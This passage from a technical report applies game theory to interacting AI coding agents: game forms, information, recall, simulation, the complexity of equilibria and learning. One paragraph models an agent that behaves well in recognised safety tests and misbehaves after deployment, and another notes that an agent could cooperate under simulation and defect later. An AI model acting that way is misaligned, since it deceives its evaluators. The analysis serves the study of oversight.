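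For a deployed agent, even the discount factor may be unclear. A training algorithm often has an explicit $\gamma$, but a language-model agent working on a repository usually doesn't. A modeller can estimate the probability that two agents will meet again and compare it with the threshold of 1/3, but this predicts their behaviour only if the chance of meeting again affects their choices.

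## Information structure and translation between the forms

This report has so far modelled the two coding agents using normal-form, extensive-form, Bayesian and stochastic games. A modeller can often convert one of these forms into another. The conversion usually preserves the payoffs and Nash equilibria, but it may make the model much larger and remove details of what each agent knew and when.

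### Converting one form into another

To turn a tree into a table, the modeller lists every player's pure strategies and fills each cell with expected payoffs. The table loses the order of moves and can be far larger than the tree, as in Kuhn poker.

To convert a normal-form game to extensive form, the modeller lets the players move one at a time and uses information sets to hide each move from those who move later. The tree has one end point per cell of the payoff table, and the order of moves is arbitrary. Garrido-Merchán points out that a simultaneous-move model can also represent turn-taking, if the state records whose turn it is and the other players' only action is to do nothing.

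Adding Harsanyi's chance move at the start turns a Bayesian game into a tree. In the game with the stubborn agent, chance first makes B ordinary or stubborn. A then moves without seeing B's type, and B moves knowing its own type but not A's move. The Nash equilibria of this tree are the Bayesian Nash equilibria of the original game. The tree contains one copy of the basic game for each combination of types, so there are two copies here, and there would be 1,024 with ten agents who each have two possible types.

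A modeller can turn a stochastic game into a tree by writing out every possible course of play. The breakable repository has only two states, but over ten steps its tree has 88,573 end points, even if each branch stops when the repository breaks. The same state appears at thousands of nodes, so a stationary strategy is hard to recognise.

An endless game has to be cut off at some step. With a discount factor of 1/2, the payoffs after the tenth step add less than 0.01 to either agent's total, but with a discount factor of 0.9 they could add almost 14. Cutting the game off also gives it a known last step, which can remove cooperation.

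| Form | What it adds | What it assumes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | Strategies and their joint payoffs | Players choose without seeing one another's choices | Order of moves and what players learn during play |
| **Extensive** | Order of moves, chance and observation | The modeller can list every course of play | What players learn between their own turns |
| **Bayesian** | Private types and beliefs about them | Players know their own types and usually share a prior | Where the types and the prior come from |
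| **Stochastic** | A state that changes with play | The current state and actions determine payoffs and the chances of each next state | Any history that the state leaves out |

### Hidden moves and hidden payoffs

Once a chance move assigns the players' types, imperfect and incomplete information look the same in the game tree, but the difference still matters. Kuhn poker has imperfect information, because neither player sees the other's card, but complete information, because both know the rules and payoffs. Two coding agents that record every action in a shared log but follow private instructions have perfect but incomplete information, since each sees every move without knowing what the other is trying to achieve.

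The beliefs also have different origins. If B hides its move, A's belief about that move comes from B's strategy, which is part of the equilibrium. A's belief about B's type starts from the prior, which the modeller has to supply before solving the game. Better logging would reveal the hidden move, but A could still only infer B's type from B's behaviour.

### Public and private observations

The classical game tree records what a player knows only when that player has to move. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) shows that the missing information cannot be recovered from the tree. It gives two games that differ in what players learn between their turns but have the same classical tree.

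Their alternative, the *factored-observation stochastic game*, splits what player $i$ observes after each step into two parts:

$$O_i = \bigl(O_{\text{priv}(i)},\ O_{\text{pub}}\bigr).$$

Every player receives the public part and knows that all the others have received it too. In poker, a player's hand is private and the bets are public. In the repository, the result of a test that one agent runs locally is private, while a merge notice sent openly to both agents is public.

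Players can all know something without it being public. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues give the example of a traveller who would like a lift from the airport and a friend who knows this and would happily give one. Unless the two have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studies a software version of this problem, in which agents share a memory but are not told that they do. Two agents might read the same note without either knowing that the other can see it.

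Public observations let a program solve a large game in parts, because each player can rule out situations that contradict the public record and knows that the others can too. Strong poker programs rely on this. One earlier method for reconstructing the public information from the classical tree alone produced only five public states along one line of play in Texas hold'em, where a person might expect 12.

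Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues prove that writing out a factored-observation game as a tree always gives perfect recall. The reverse conversion works for any perfect-recall tree in which the players can keep track of time. It may require adding dummy moves, but these increase the tree's size at most quadratically. Neither conversion helps if agents open a channel that the modeller left out.

### When more information hurts

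In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a lone agent guesses the result of a coin toss. It is right half the time if it can't see the coin and always right if it can. Extra information can't make a rational lone agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it.

Players may respond to what another player knows. Suppose the two coding agents are in the mixed equilibrium, where each earns 2. If B secretly sees A's move, it can do the opposite and earn $\tfrac12\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot 1=2.5$. But once A knows that B can see its move, they are playing the sequential game, where A pushes and B's payoff falls to 1. B would like to promise to ignore what it sees, but that promise would be another empty threat.

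Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, studied small changes to a game's parameters, including how accurately players observe one another. They proved that if the modeller does not restrict the allowed changes in advance, then, except in special cases, at least one change gives a player more information but a lower payoff.

The harm can also affect both players. In one example from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can buy a chance to see the opponent's move, and the opponent has a safe option. When the information gets cheaper, the opponent takes the safe option more often to avoid being exploited, and both players earn less.

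*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples of almost every pattern of who benefits from information, including cases where it helps only the player who doesn't receive it. The exception is zero-sum games, under certain conditions. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. The class covers games where one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other, as when all the players share a single payoff. Even in these games, the players still have to coordinate on the best equilibrium.

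### Common knowledge and the email game

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even when a very large but finite number of these levels hold, players can act very differently than they would under common knowledge.

The following version uses the structure from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022). A new interface for the shared code is ready with probability 0.4, and only agent A can check. Each agent then builds on the old interface or the new one. Each earns 1 if both use the new interface when it is ready, or if both use the old one when it isn't. An agent that uses the new interface alone gets −2, and all other payoffs are 0.

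If the new interface is ready, A's software emails B, B's software confirms, A's software confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability 0.01, so the exchange lasts 100 messages on average. Each agent sees only how many messages its own software has sent.

Suppose A uses the old interface whenever the new one isn't ready. If B receives nothing, the odds are 0.6 to 0.004 that the new interface isn't ready, so B uses the old one.

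Suppose A has sent one message and received no reply. Either A's message was lost, with probability 0.01, or B's reply was, with probability $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. A therefore puts the chance that its message was lost at 50.3%, and in that case B uses the old interface. A's expected payoff from the new interface is at most $-2(0.503)+0.497\approx-0.51$, while the old one gives 0. So A uses the old interface too, although it knows the new one is ready.

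The same reasoning applies to B after its first reply, then to A after its second message, and so on. However many messages get through, both agents use the old interface and earn 0. If readiness were common knowledge, there would be an equilibrium in which both use the new interface and earn 1 each.

The open-ended confirmations cause the problem. If the protocol stopped after A's first message, A would expect that message to arrive 99% of the time. A could then use the new interface whenever it was ready, and B could use it whenever the message arrived. A would earn 0.97 on average when the interface was ready.

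The argument also works only if the loss from using the new interface alone is large enough. If that payoff were −0.5 instead of −2, A could use the new interface even without a reply. An agent that can follow only a few steps of the argument might also use the new interface after a long exchange, and would usually do better if its partner did the same.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that a mediator can help two agents coordinate by informing both directly, provided the messages are reliable enough. *Faulty Communication* finds that the coordination problem persists under more realistic timing and also arises in larger groups that meet publicly but never all together.

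Uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when messages always arrive. Suppose a message takes one or two seconds to arrive and the recipient doesn't know when the sender sent it. Under the usual definition, its content never becomes common knowledge, because everyone would have to learn at the same instant that it had become so. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, propose a definition based on events instead of clock time. When sending the message, the sender knows that the recipient, when receiving it, will know that the sender knew, and so on. Under this definition, guaranteed delivery is enough for common knowledge, but the unreliable messages in the email game still don't produce it.

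Language-model agents might reach a weaker form of common knowledge by talking. *Who Knows Who Knows?* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying this with a keys-and-doors scenario in which several agents must align their beliefs.

### Forgetting and copying

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues remark that no real game against people can force a player to forget. Software developers, however, can easily build agents that forget. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, list several reasons to build such agents, including privacy rules and the need to simplify large games. They add that several copies of an agent can be modelled as one forgetful player, because no copy knows what another has just seen.

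The best-known example is the *absent-minded driver*, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether it has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit gives 0, leaving at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. A driver that always leaves gets 0, and one that always continues gets 1. If it continues with probability $p$ at each exit, it expects

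$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, with a value of 4/3. Here randomising helps even though there is no opponent to confuse.

The driver may reconsider when it reaches an exit. Under this plan it always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so it can put a probability of 3/5 on being at the first. If it could now choose a new $p$ for both exits, the best choice given these beliefs would be 1/3. If instead it can change only its present action, and will still continue with probability 2/3 at any later exit, then leaving now earns $\tfrac25\cdot4=1.6$ and continuing earns $\tfrac35\cdot2+\tfrac25\cdot1=1.6$, so it gains nothing by abandoning the plan. Tewolde and colleagues call a strategy with this property an equilibrium based on *causal decision theory*.

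Safety tests can create the same problem. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes simulated tests of AI agents among its cases. Suppose a developer deploys an agent only if it behaves well in a test. The agent gets 0 for misbehaving in the test, 4 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well throughout. If it can recognise the test, it behaves well there, misbehaves after deployment and gets 4. If it can't tell the test from deployment, it is in the driver's position, and its best strategy leads to misbehaviour after deployment only 2/9 of the time.

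Further tests reduce this risk. With $n$ tests that the agent can't distinguish from deployment, its expected payoff is $p^n(4-3p)$, where $p$ is the probability of behaving well each time. With two tests, the best $p$ is 8/9, and with three or more it is 1, so the agent always behaves well. The calculation assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff and has no evidence about whether it is in a test.

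In larger problems, even one forgetful player's best strategy is hard to compute. The 2026 study generated 61 problems and found that a commercial solver designed to guarantee the best answer failed on all but the tiny ones. Methods that only look for a strategy that no small change would improve did much better. The fastest were versions of *regret matching*, which favours actions that would have done better so far. They were often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods.

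With more than one player, an equilibrium may not exist. In an example from the 2024 paper, a footballer chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot succeeds only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If either player favours one side, the other can exploit it. If both choose evenly, the footballer's two choices differ half the time, so the footballer would do better by always picking the same side, but the goalkeeper would then dive to that side. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because the footballer, like the attacker that forgot its first pick, must randomise each choice separately.

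Copies of an agent face a related problem in the repository game. If each copy takes the other's choice as fixed, the only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one, which gives each copy an expected payoff of 2. If each copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, it yields, because each gets 3 if both yield and 0 if both push. Which way a trained agent reasons is an empirical question.

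In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models told they were playing a copy of themselves became better at both matching the copy's choice and choosing differently. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* cites Hayler and colleagues, who found that agents coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models.

Forgetting can also be an advantage. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies agents that can commit to forgetting. If B could prove in advance that it would forget A's move before choosing, the agents would be back in the simultaneous game, where B may get more than 1. An agent could similarly inspect information before deciding whether to buy it, and forget it if it declined.

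The other party has to believe that no hidden copy remains. Schlegel and Sun suggest *trusted execution environments*, hardware that isolates a program and can prove which code is running. However, attackers have found ways to extract information from such systems.

### Being simulated

A player can also run a software agent before dealing with it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what another will do. In its main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant made by a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the full $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect, so she refuses and neither side gains.

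Now suppose Alice can simulate the assistant for $7,000. In one equilibrium, she simulates it five-sixths of the time and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while Bobble makes it defect 7% of the time. Defection succeeds only when Alice doesn't simulate, so it earns Bobble an average of $150{,}000/6=25{,}000$ dollars, the same as cooperation. Alice gains $16,250 on average. The old equilibrium, in which she refuses without simulating, remains.

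If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five-sixths of the time, because this rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but Bobble's rate of defection would fall to 1%. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that when mistrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

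In other games, simulation can harm both players. In another of their examples, two people could run a profitable business together, but one could then simulate the other's choice of password and steal the money. The potential victim expects this and refuses to join.

In the repository game, how the ability to simulate A affects B depends on the price of simulating. Both pure equilibria remain at any positive price. The mixed equilibrium remains only if the price is at least 0.5, the amount B would gain by secretly seeing A's move. At a price of 0.1, it is replaced by a different mixed equilibrium in which A yields 90% of the time, while B pushes 75% of the time and otherwise simulates. B then earns 3.6 and A earns 1. But if someone paid B to simulate, B would always do so and A would always push, so B would get only 1 plus the payment.

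These results assume that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any random draw. To predict a language-model agent this well, B would need A's model, full context and random seed. A's developer could also supply false code or change the agent after the simulation. An agent that recognised the simulation could cooperate there and defect afterwards.

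## Theorems on computing and learning equilibria

The earlier example games were small enough to solve by hand, but AI agents often face much larger ones without being given the solution. Computer scientists have studied how long a program that knows the whole game takes to find an equilibrium, and game theorists have studied whether players who keep adjusting to one another will reach one.

### Finding an equilibrium

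For a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds an equilibrium in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for general-sum games, even with two players. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium always exists. NP-completeness, the usual sign that a problem is hard, therefore doesn't suit this problem, because it is meant for questions whose answer may be no. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD for problems of this kind.

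The model problem for PPAD is a search along a line. Arrows join a vast set of points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so they form separate lines and loops. A short program reports the neighbours of any point. One known point begins a line, which must end somewhere, and the task is to find that end or an end of any other line. Following the arrows works eventually, but there can be $2^{100}$ points if each is labelled with 100 binary digits, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in general. A problem is in PPAD if a program can quickly translate it into this search, and it is PPAD-complete if the search can also be quickly translated into it.

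By 2006 two teams had proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. A fast algorithm for this problem would therefore yield fast algorithms for every other problem in PPAD. It would also refute at least one of two standard cryptographic assumptions, as Nir Bitansky and colleagues showed in 2022. With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, so a program that outputs fractions can only approximate them. Finding a particularly good equilibrium can be NP-hard, because such an equilibrium may not exist. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a stated payoff.

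These results concern the hardest games of each size, and games with more regular payoffs can be easier. In an *anonymous game*, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the others choose each action, as in the example of 16 interchangeable coding agents. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Liu, 2026) reports that a program can approximate an equilibrium of these games to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time if the number of actions is fixed. It also proves that finding an equilibrium to very high accuracy is still PPAD-complete, even when each player has only two actions.

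Correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria in a payoff table, because their defining conditions are linear. This advantage may disappear when players have too many strategies to list. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) studied games where each player chooses a point in a many-dimensional region with flat sides, for example by dividing a budget among many uses. They proved that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium of these games is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. For game trees, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows that finding a correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Its method uses an approximate Nash equilibrium to decide which strategies to include, then calculates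 exact probabilities for them.

### Settling for an approximation

In an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy, with all payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A simple method guarantees ε = 1/2 for two players, A and B. It starts with any strategy for A, finds B's best response to it, and then finds A's best response to that. B plays its best response, and A plays each of its two strategies with probability 1/2. Each player best-responds at least half the time and can lose at most 1 otherwise, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching.

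Better polynomial-time methods reduced the guarantee to 0.3393 in 2008 and to 1/3 about fifteen years later. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) reduced it to about 0.3095. Like the two earlier methods, its algorithm adjusts both strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains until no small change helps, then builds a better pair of strategies from that point. OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) cites a later improvement to 0.3092.

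A guarantee of a 0.31-approximate equilibrium can still be useless for predicting what agents will do. In the repository game, where payoffs run from 0 to 4, no agent can gain more than 1 by switching strategies, which is 0.25 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every pair of strategies, including the one where the agents always collide, is therefore a 0.25-approximate equilibrium and meets the 0.31 guarantee.

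A slower method works for any fixed error ε, however small. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game with $N$ actions per player has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ of them. A program can search all such small mixtures in time $N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}$. This running time is *quasipolynomial*, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For $N = 1{,}000$, $N^{\log_2 N}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^N$ is about $10^{301}$.

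The guarantees get worse as players are added. A simple polynomial-time method achieves an error of $1-1/m$ with $m$ players, while every set of strategies meets an error of 1. Tang and colleagues improved the guarantee to $1-\sigma/m$ for any fixed σ below about 1.587, once $m$ is large enough. Much better guarantees may not be possible in polynomial time. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that, if a conjecture called PPAD-ETH holds, no fixed error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every number of players.

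### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many lower bounds on running times used to rest on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). It concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables meets a list of conditions with three variables each. According to ETH, the time this takes must grow exponentially with $n$. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that take time

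$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The PPAD-completeness results still hold because they do not depend on ETH. PPAD-ETH is a separate conjecture that the line search takes close to exponential time. Deng and colleagues note that its original form already allows for savings as small as those of the new algorithms. A stricter form without that allowance would have been refuted along with ETH, because a program can rewrite the line search as a 3SAT problem of about the same size. Aviad Rubinstein's 2016 proof also relies on PPAD-ETH. It shows that finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game requires quasipolynomial time when the permitted error is a small enough constant.

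A month before the refutation, Golowich (2026) proved in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* that the 2003 search method is nearly the best possible when the permitted error shrinks as the game grows. The proof assumes PPAD-ETH and a second conjecture, PCP for PPAD. An OpenAI preprint has since reported a proof of PCP for PPAD.

Golowich's other theorem does assume ETH. It gives a lower bound on the time needed to estimate the best payoff a team can achieve in a *free game*, which amounts to a common-payoff Bayesian game with independent types. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein also used ETH in 2015 to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes quasipolynomial time. Both results need a new assumption in place of ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose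 the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for some fixed δ above 0. They show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent. Golowich's bound already allows a small loss in the exponent, so it should hold unchanged, and the 2015 bound should hold in a slightly weaker form.

The refutation has so far had no practical effect on solving games. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that one family of the new algorithms can't beat older ones on general 3SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

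### Stochastic games

Shapley's value iteration can be very slow when the players are patient. With a discount factor of 0.999999, it could need 2.3 million rounds for each additional decimal place. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a method that approximates the values of Shapley's games in quasipolynomial time and depends much less on the discount factor. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for the value of every state. In each round it works out which limit it can safely move inwards by an eighth of the distance between them. It does this by solving versions of the problem with half as many states and combining many weak answers by majority vote.

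OpenAI has announced a related result, a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for *mean-payoff games*. In these games, two players take turns moving a token around a network in which each link has a number. One player wants a low long-run average of the numbers on the links used, and the other wants a high one. The best earlier algorithms either were fast only when the links had small whole numbers or relied on randomness and took much longer than quasipolynomial time. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026), which notes OpenAI's announcement, shows that finding one player's optimal strategy remains as hard as solving the whole game even if the other player's optimal strategy is known. A best response to that strategy is easy to compute, but it may do badly if the opponent switches to another strategy.

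Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for these games. One approach would be to compute a *Tarski fixed point*, a point that an order-preserving map leaves unchanged, since that would also give the values of Shapley's games. But *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) makes this approach look unpromising.

General-sum stochastic games are harder. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang showed in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium, in which policies don't change over time, is PPAD-hard even with only two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed permitted error. Allowing the players to correlate their actions doesn't help, because only one of them acts in any state. A single agent, by contrast, can efficiently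 learn a near-optimal stationary policy. The difficulty in games comes from requiring the equilibrium to be stationary. If policies may change over time, a program can cut the game off at a distant step and work backwards. The paper gives an efficient learning method that uses this approach to find a correlated kind of equilibrium.

### Learning against a moving target

When two agents learn at once, each one's learning makes the other's data out of date, whereas an agent learning alone collects data from an environment that stays the same. In the repository game, pushing earns A an average of 3.6 while B yields 90% of the time. If B then learns to push and yields only 10% of the time, pushing earns A an average of 0.4, even though the repository and the payoffs haven't changed.

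Suppose each agent always plays the best response to the other's last action. If both start by yielding, both will push next, then both yield, and they will keep alternating indefinitely. They average 1.5 each, less than the 2 they would get in the mixed equilibrium. If they adjusted one at a time, they would reach a pure equilibrium after a single change. In rock-paper-scissors, however, best responses cycle forever even if the agents take turns.

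### What no-regret learning reaches

A player can guard against a changing opponent by aiming for low *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned in hindsight with the best fixed action. Over $T$ rounds, player $i$'s average regret is

$$R_i(T)=\max_{b_i}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(b_i,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\bigr],$$

where $a^t$ is the combination of actions in round $t$.

A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that a player's average regret is at most zero in the long run, whatever the other players do. One such algorithm is multiplicative weights, which gives each action a weight and increases it after every round according to what the action would have earned. The player then picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $k$ actions, the expected average regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{(\ln k)/2T}$ if the weights change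 at a suitable rate. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.006. The player doesn't need to know the others' payoffs.

If every player uses such an algorithm, the record of their joint actions approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are distributions σ over joint actions that satisfy

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(a)\ \ge\ \sum_a\sigma(a)\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every fixed action $b_i$. This is the same as saying that nobody has any regret. It is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium, where a player must also have no reason to deviate after seeing its own recommendation.

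Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between coarse correlated equilibrium and correlated equilibrium. Suppose two programs play rock, paper and scissors equally often and always tie. Each averages 0, and any fixed action would also have averaged 0 against the other's record, so neither has any regret. But a program that replaced every rock with paper would win the third of rounds in which both now play rock, raising its average to 1/3 per round. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often say no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibrium when it reaches only the coarse kind. Learning rules that also eliminate *swap regret*, the gain from replacing one action with another wherever it occurred, lead to correlated equilibrium.

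No-regret learning works well in two-player zero-sum games because each player's average strategy approaches an equilibrium strategy. The two tying programs, for example, already play each action one third of the time on average, which is the equilibrium. Because the averages converge, many poker programs use the average of their strategies from training rather than the last one.

In other games, agents with no regret may still earn low payoffs. Two no-regret agents in the repository could spend a third of their rounds colliding and a third in each pure equilibrium, for an average of 5/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret learner can do badly against a partner that reciprocates. If the second download program plays tit-for-tat, the first can earn 3 per round by always throttling. But against any fixed sequence of the second program's actions, sending at full speed would have earned more,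 so a no-regret learner ends up sending at full speed almost all the time and earns about 1. Regret measures how much more another action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, assuming those moves would have stayed the same.

### Two impossibility theorems

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no learning rule in a large class converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. Under these rules, players adjust their mixed strategies smoothly and deterministically over time, and each player's adjustment depends only on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs. Such rules are called *uncoupled* because they ignore the other players' payoffs.

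A rough version of the argument uses a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as one where A wants to match B's action and B wants to differ. When B plays its equilibrium mix, A is indifferent between its actions. A's own equilibrium mix depends on B's payoffs, which A doesn't know, so A's current mix might already be the right one. A's rule must therefore leave that mix unchanged, which means A never directly corrects its own errors, and neither does B. The agents only react to each other, and apart from some borderline cases that the theorem excludes, that isn't enough to bring them to equilibrium.

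Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped the assumption that rules are uncoupled. Their 2023 theorem covers every deterministic, continuous rule that calculates the next set of mixed strategies from the current one, even if it uses all the players' payoffs. In some games, no such rule both stays at every equilibrium and converges to equilibrium from every starting point. Those games have unusual, finely balanced payoffs, but the researchers proved a similar failure for approximate equilibria with a small enough error. That failure occurs in a non-negligible set of games, so a small change to the payoffs would not always avoid it.

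Neither theorem implies that learning fails in every game. In the repository game, for example, many simple learning rules converge to one of the pure equilibria. The theorems also do not cover rules that use randomness and memory. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists.

Random search can take a long time. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein that players who initially know only their own payoffs may have to exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of players. This holds even when each player has only two actions and a small share of players are allowed to play actions that aren't close to a best response. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven hypothesis, so new algorithms can't overturn it.

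### Which equilibrium learning selects

When learning converges, the payoffs and the noise in the learning process can determine which equilibrium it reaches. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses the stag gets 4 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both hunt hares.

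Suppose that at each step one hunter, picked at random, reconsiders its action. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff against the other hunter's current choice and $\tau$ is the amount of noise. With $\tau = 0.5$, a hunter reconsidering at the stag equilibrium switches to hare about 12% of the time, because switching lowers its payoff by only 1. A hunter reconsidering at the hare equilibrium switches to stag about 0.25% of the time, because switching lowers its payoff by 3. In the long run, both hunt hares 97.7% of the time and both hunt the stag 1.8% of the time. As the noise falls towards zero, the share of time both hunt hares rises towards 100%.

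The learners thus end up with 3 each when they could have had 4. Game theorists call the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant* because hunting hares is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. The stag is worth hunting only if the other hunter joins in at least three-quarters of the time.

However, the long-run percentages can be a poor guide to real training runs, because with very little noise the hunters could stay in the stag equilibrium for longer than any run lasts. The starting point then matters more than risk dominance, and a developer might get a better outcome by training both agents to cooperate before they start adapting to each other.

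### Learners that form beliefs

Unlike players who follow the learning rules above, a Bayesian learner tries to work out the opponent's strategy. The learner starts with a belief about that strategy for the whole repeated game, updates it after every round and plays a best response to it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player's initial belief gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (the *grain of truth* condition), the players' predictions eventually become accurate and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

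A very small grain of truth can be enough. Suppose A assigns 1% probability to B's true strategy, which is to alternate between Push and Yield, and 99% to B tossing a fair coin each round. Each round doubles the odds of the true strategy, so after ten rounds A considers it 91% likely.

In 1997 John Nachbar objected that a player's best response may not be among the strategies the opponent considers possible. For both players' beliefs to have a grain of truth, each must consider the other's best response possible. Nachbar showed that in many repeated games this condition fails if the players consider broad and even-handed sets of strategies, meaning that a player who considers one strategy also considers simple variations on it. The same problem arises if they consider every strategy that a computer program can carry out, because the best response to a belief over all of them may not be computable.

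Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a way around this in 2016 using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. It answers randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor used reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs over the class. Players who use this class learn to predict one another in known repeated games. A computer can approximate the construction as closely as desired, but nobody has a practical version.

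Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies this line of work to language models. Language models don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so Kang assumes that an agent randomly draws one hypothesis about its opponent, with probability proportional to how likely the agent thinks that hypothesis is, and responds to it. Under certain assumptions, such agents eventually play almost as they would in some equilibrium of the repeated game. Agents that predict and respond to only the opponent's next move reach an equilibrium of the one-shot game, but they generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on future payoffs.

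Kang tested these predictions on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, and the results matched them. The model played a copy of itself in five repeated games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to a game about marketing promotions. It played each game in three ways: with no special procedure, by predicting only the next move, and by drawing a hypothesis about the opponent's whole strategy and planning ahead.

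The theorem assumes a grain of truth but does not show that language models have one. Copies of one model are more likely to meet this condition than agents from different developers, so the experiment is a favourable test. The theorem also excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors but not the repository game. Because of the folk theorem, we can infer little about agents' payoffs from knowing that they reach some equilibrium of a repeated game.

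### Is equilibrium the right target?

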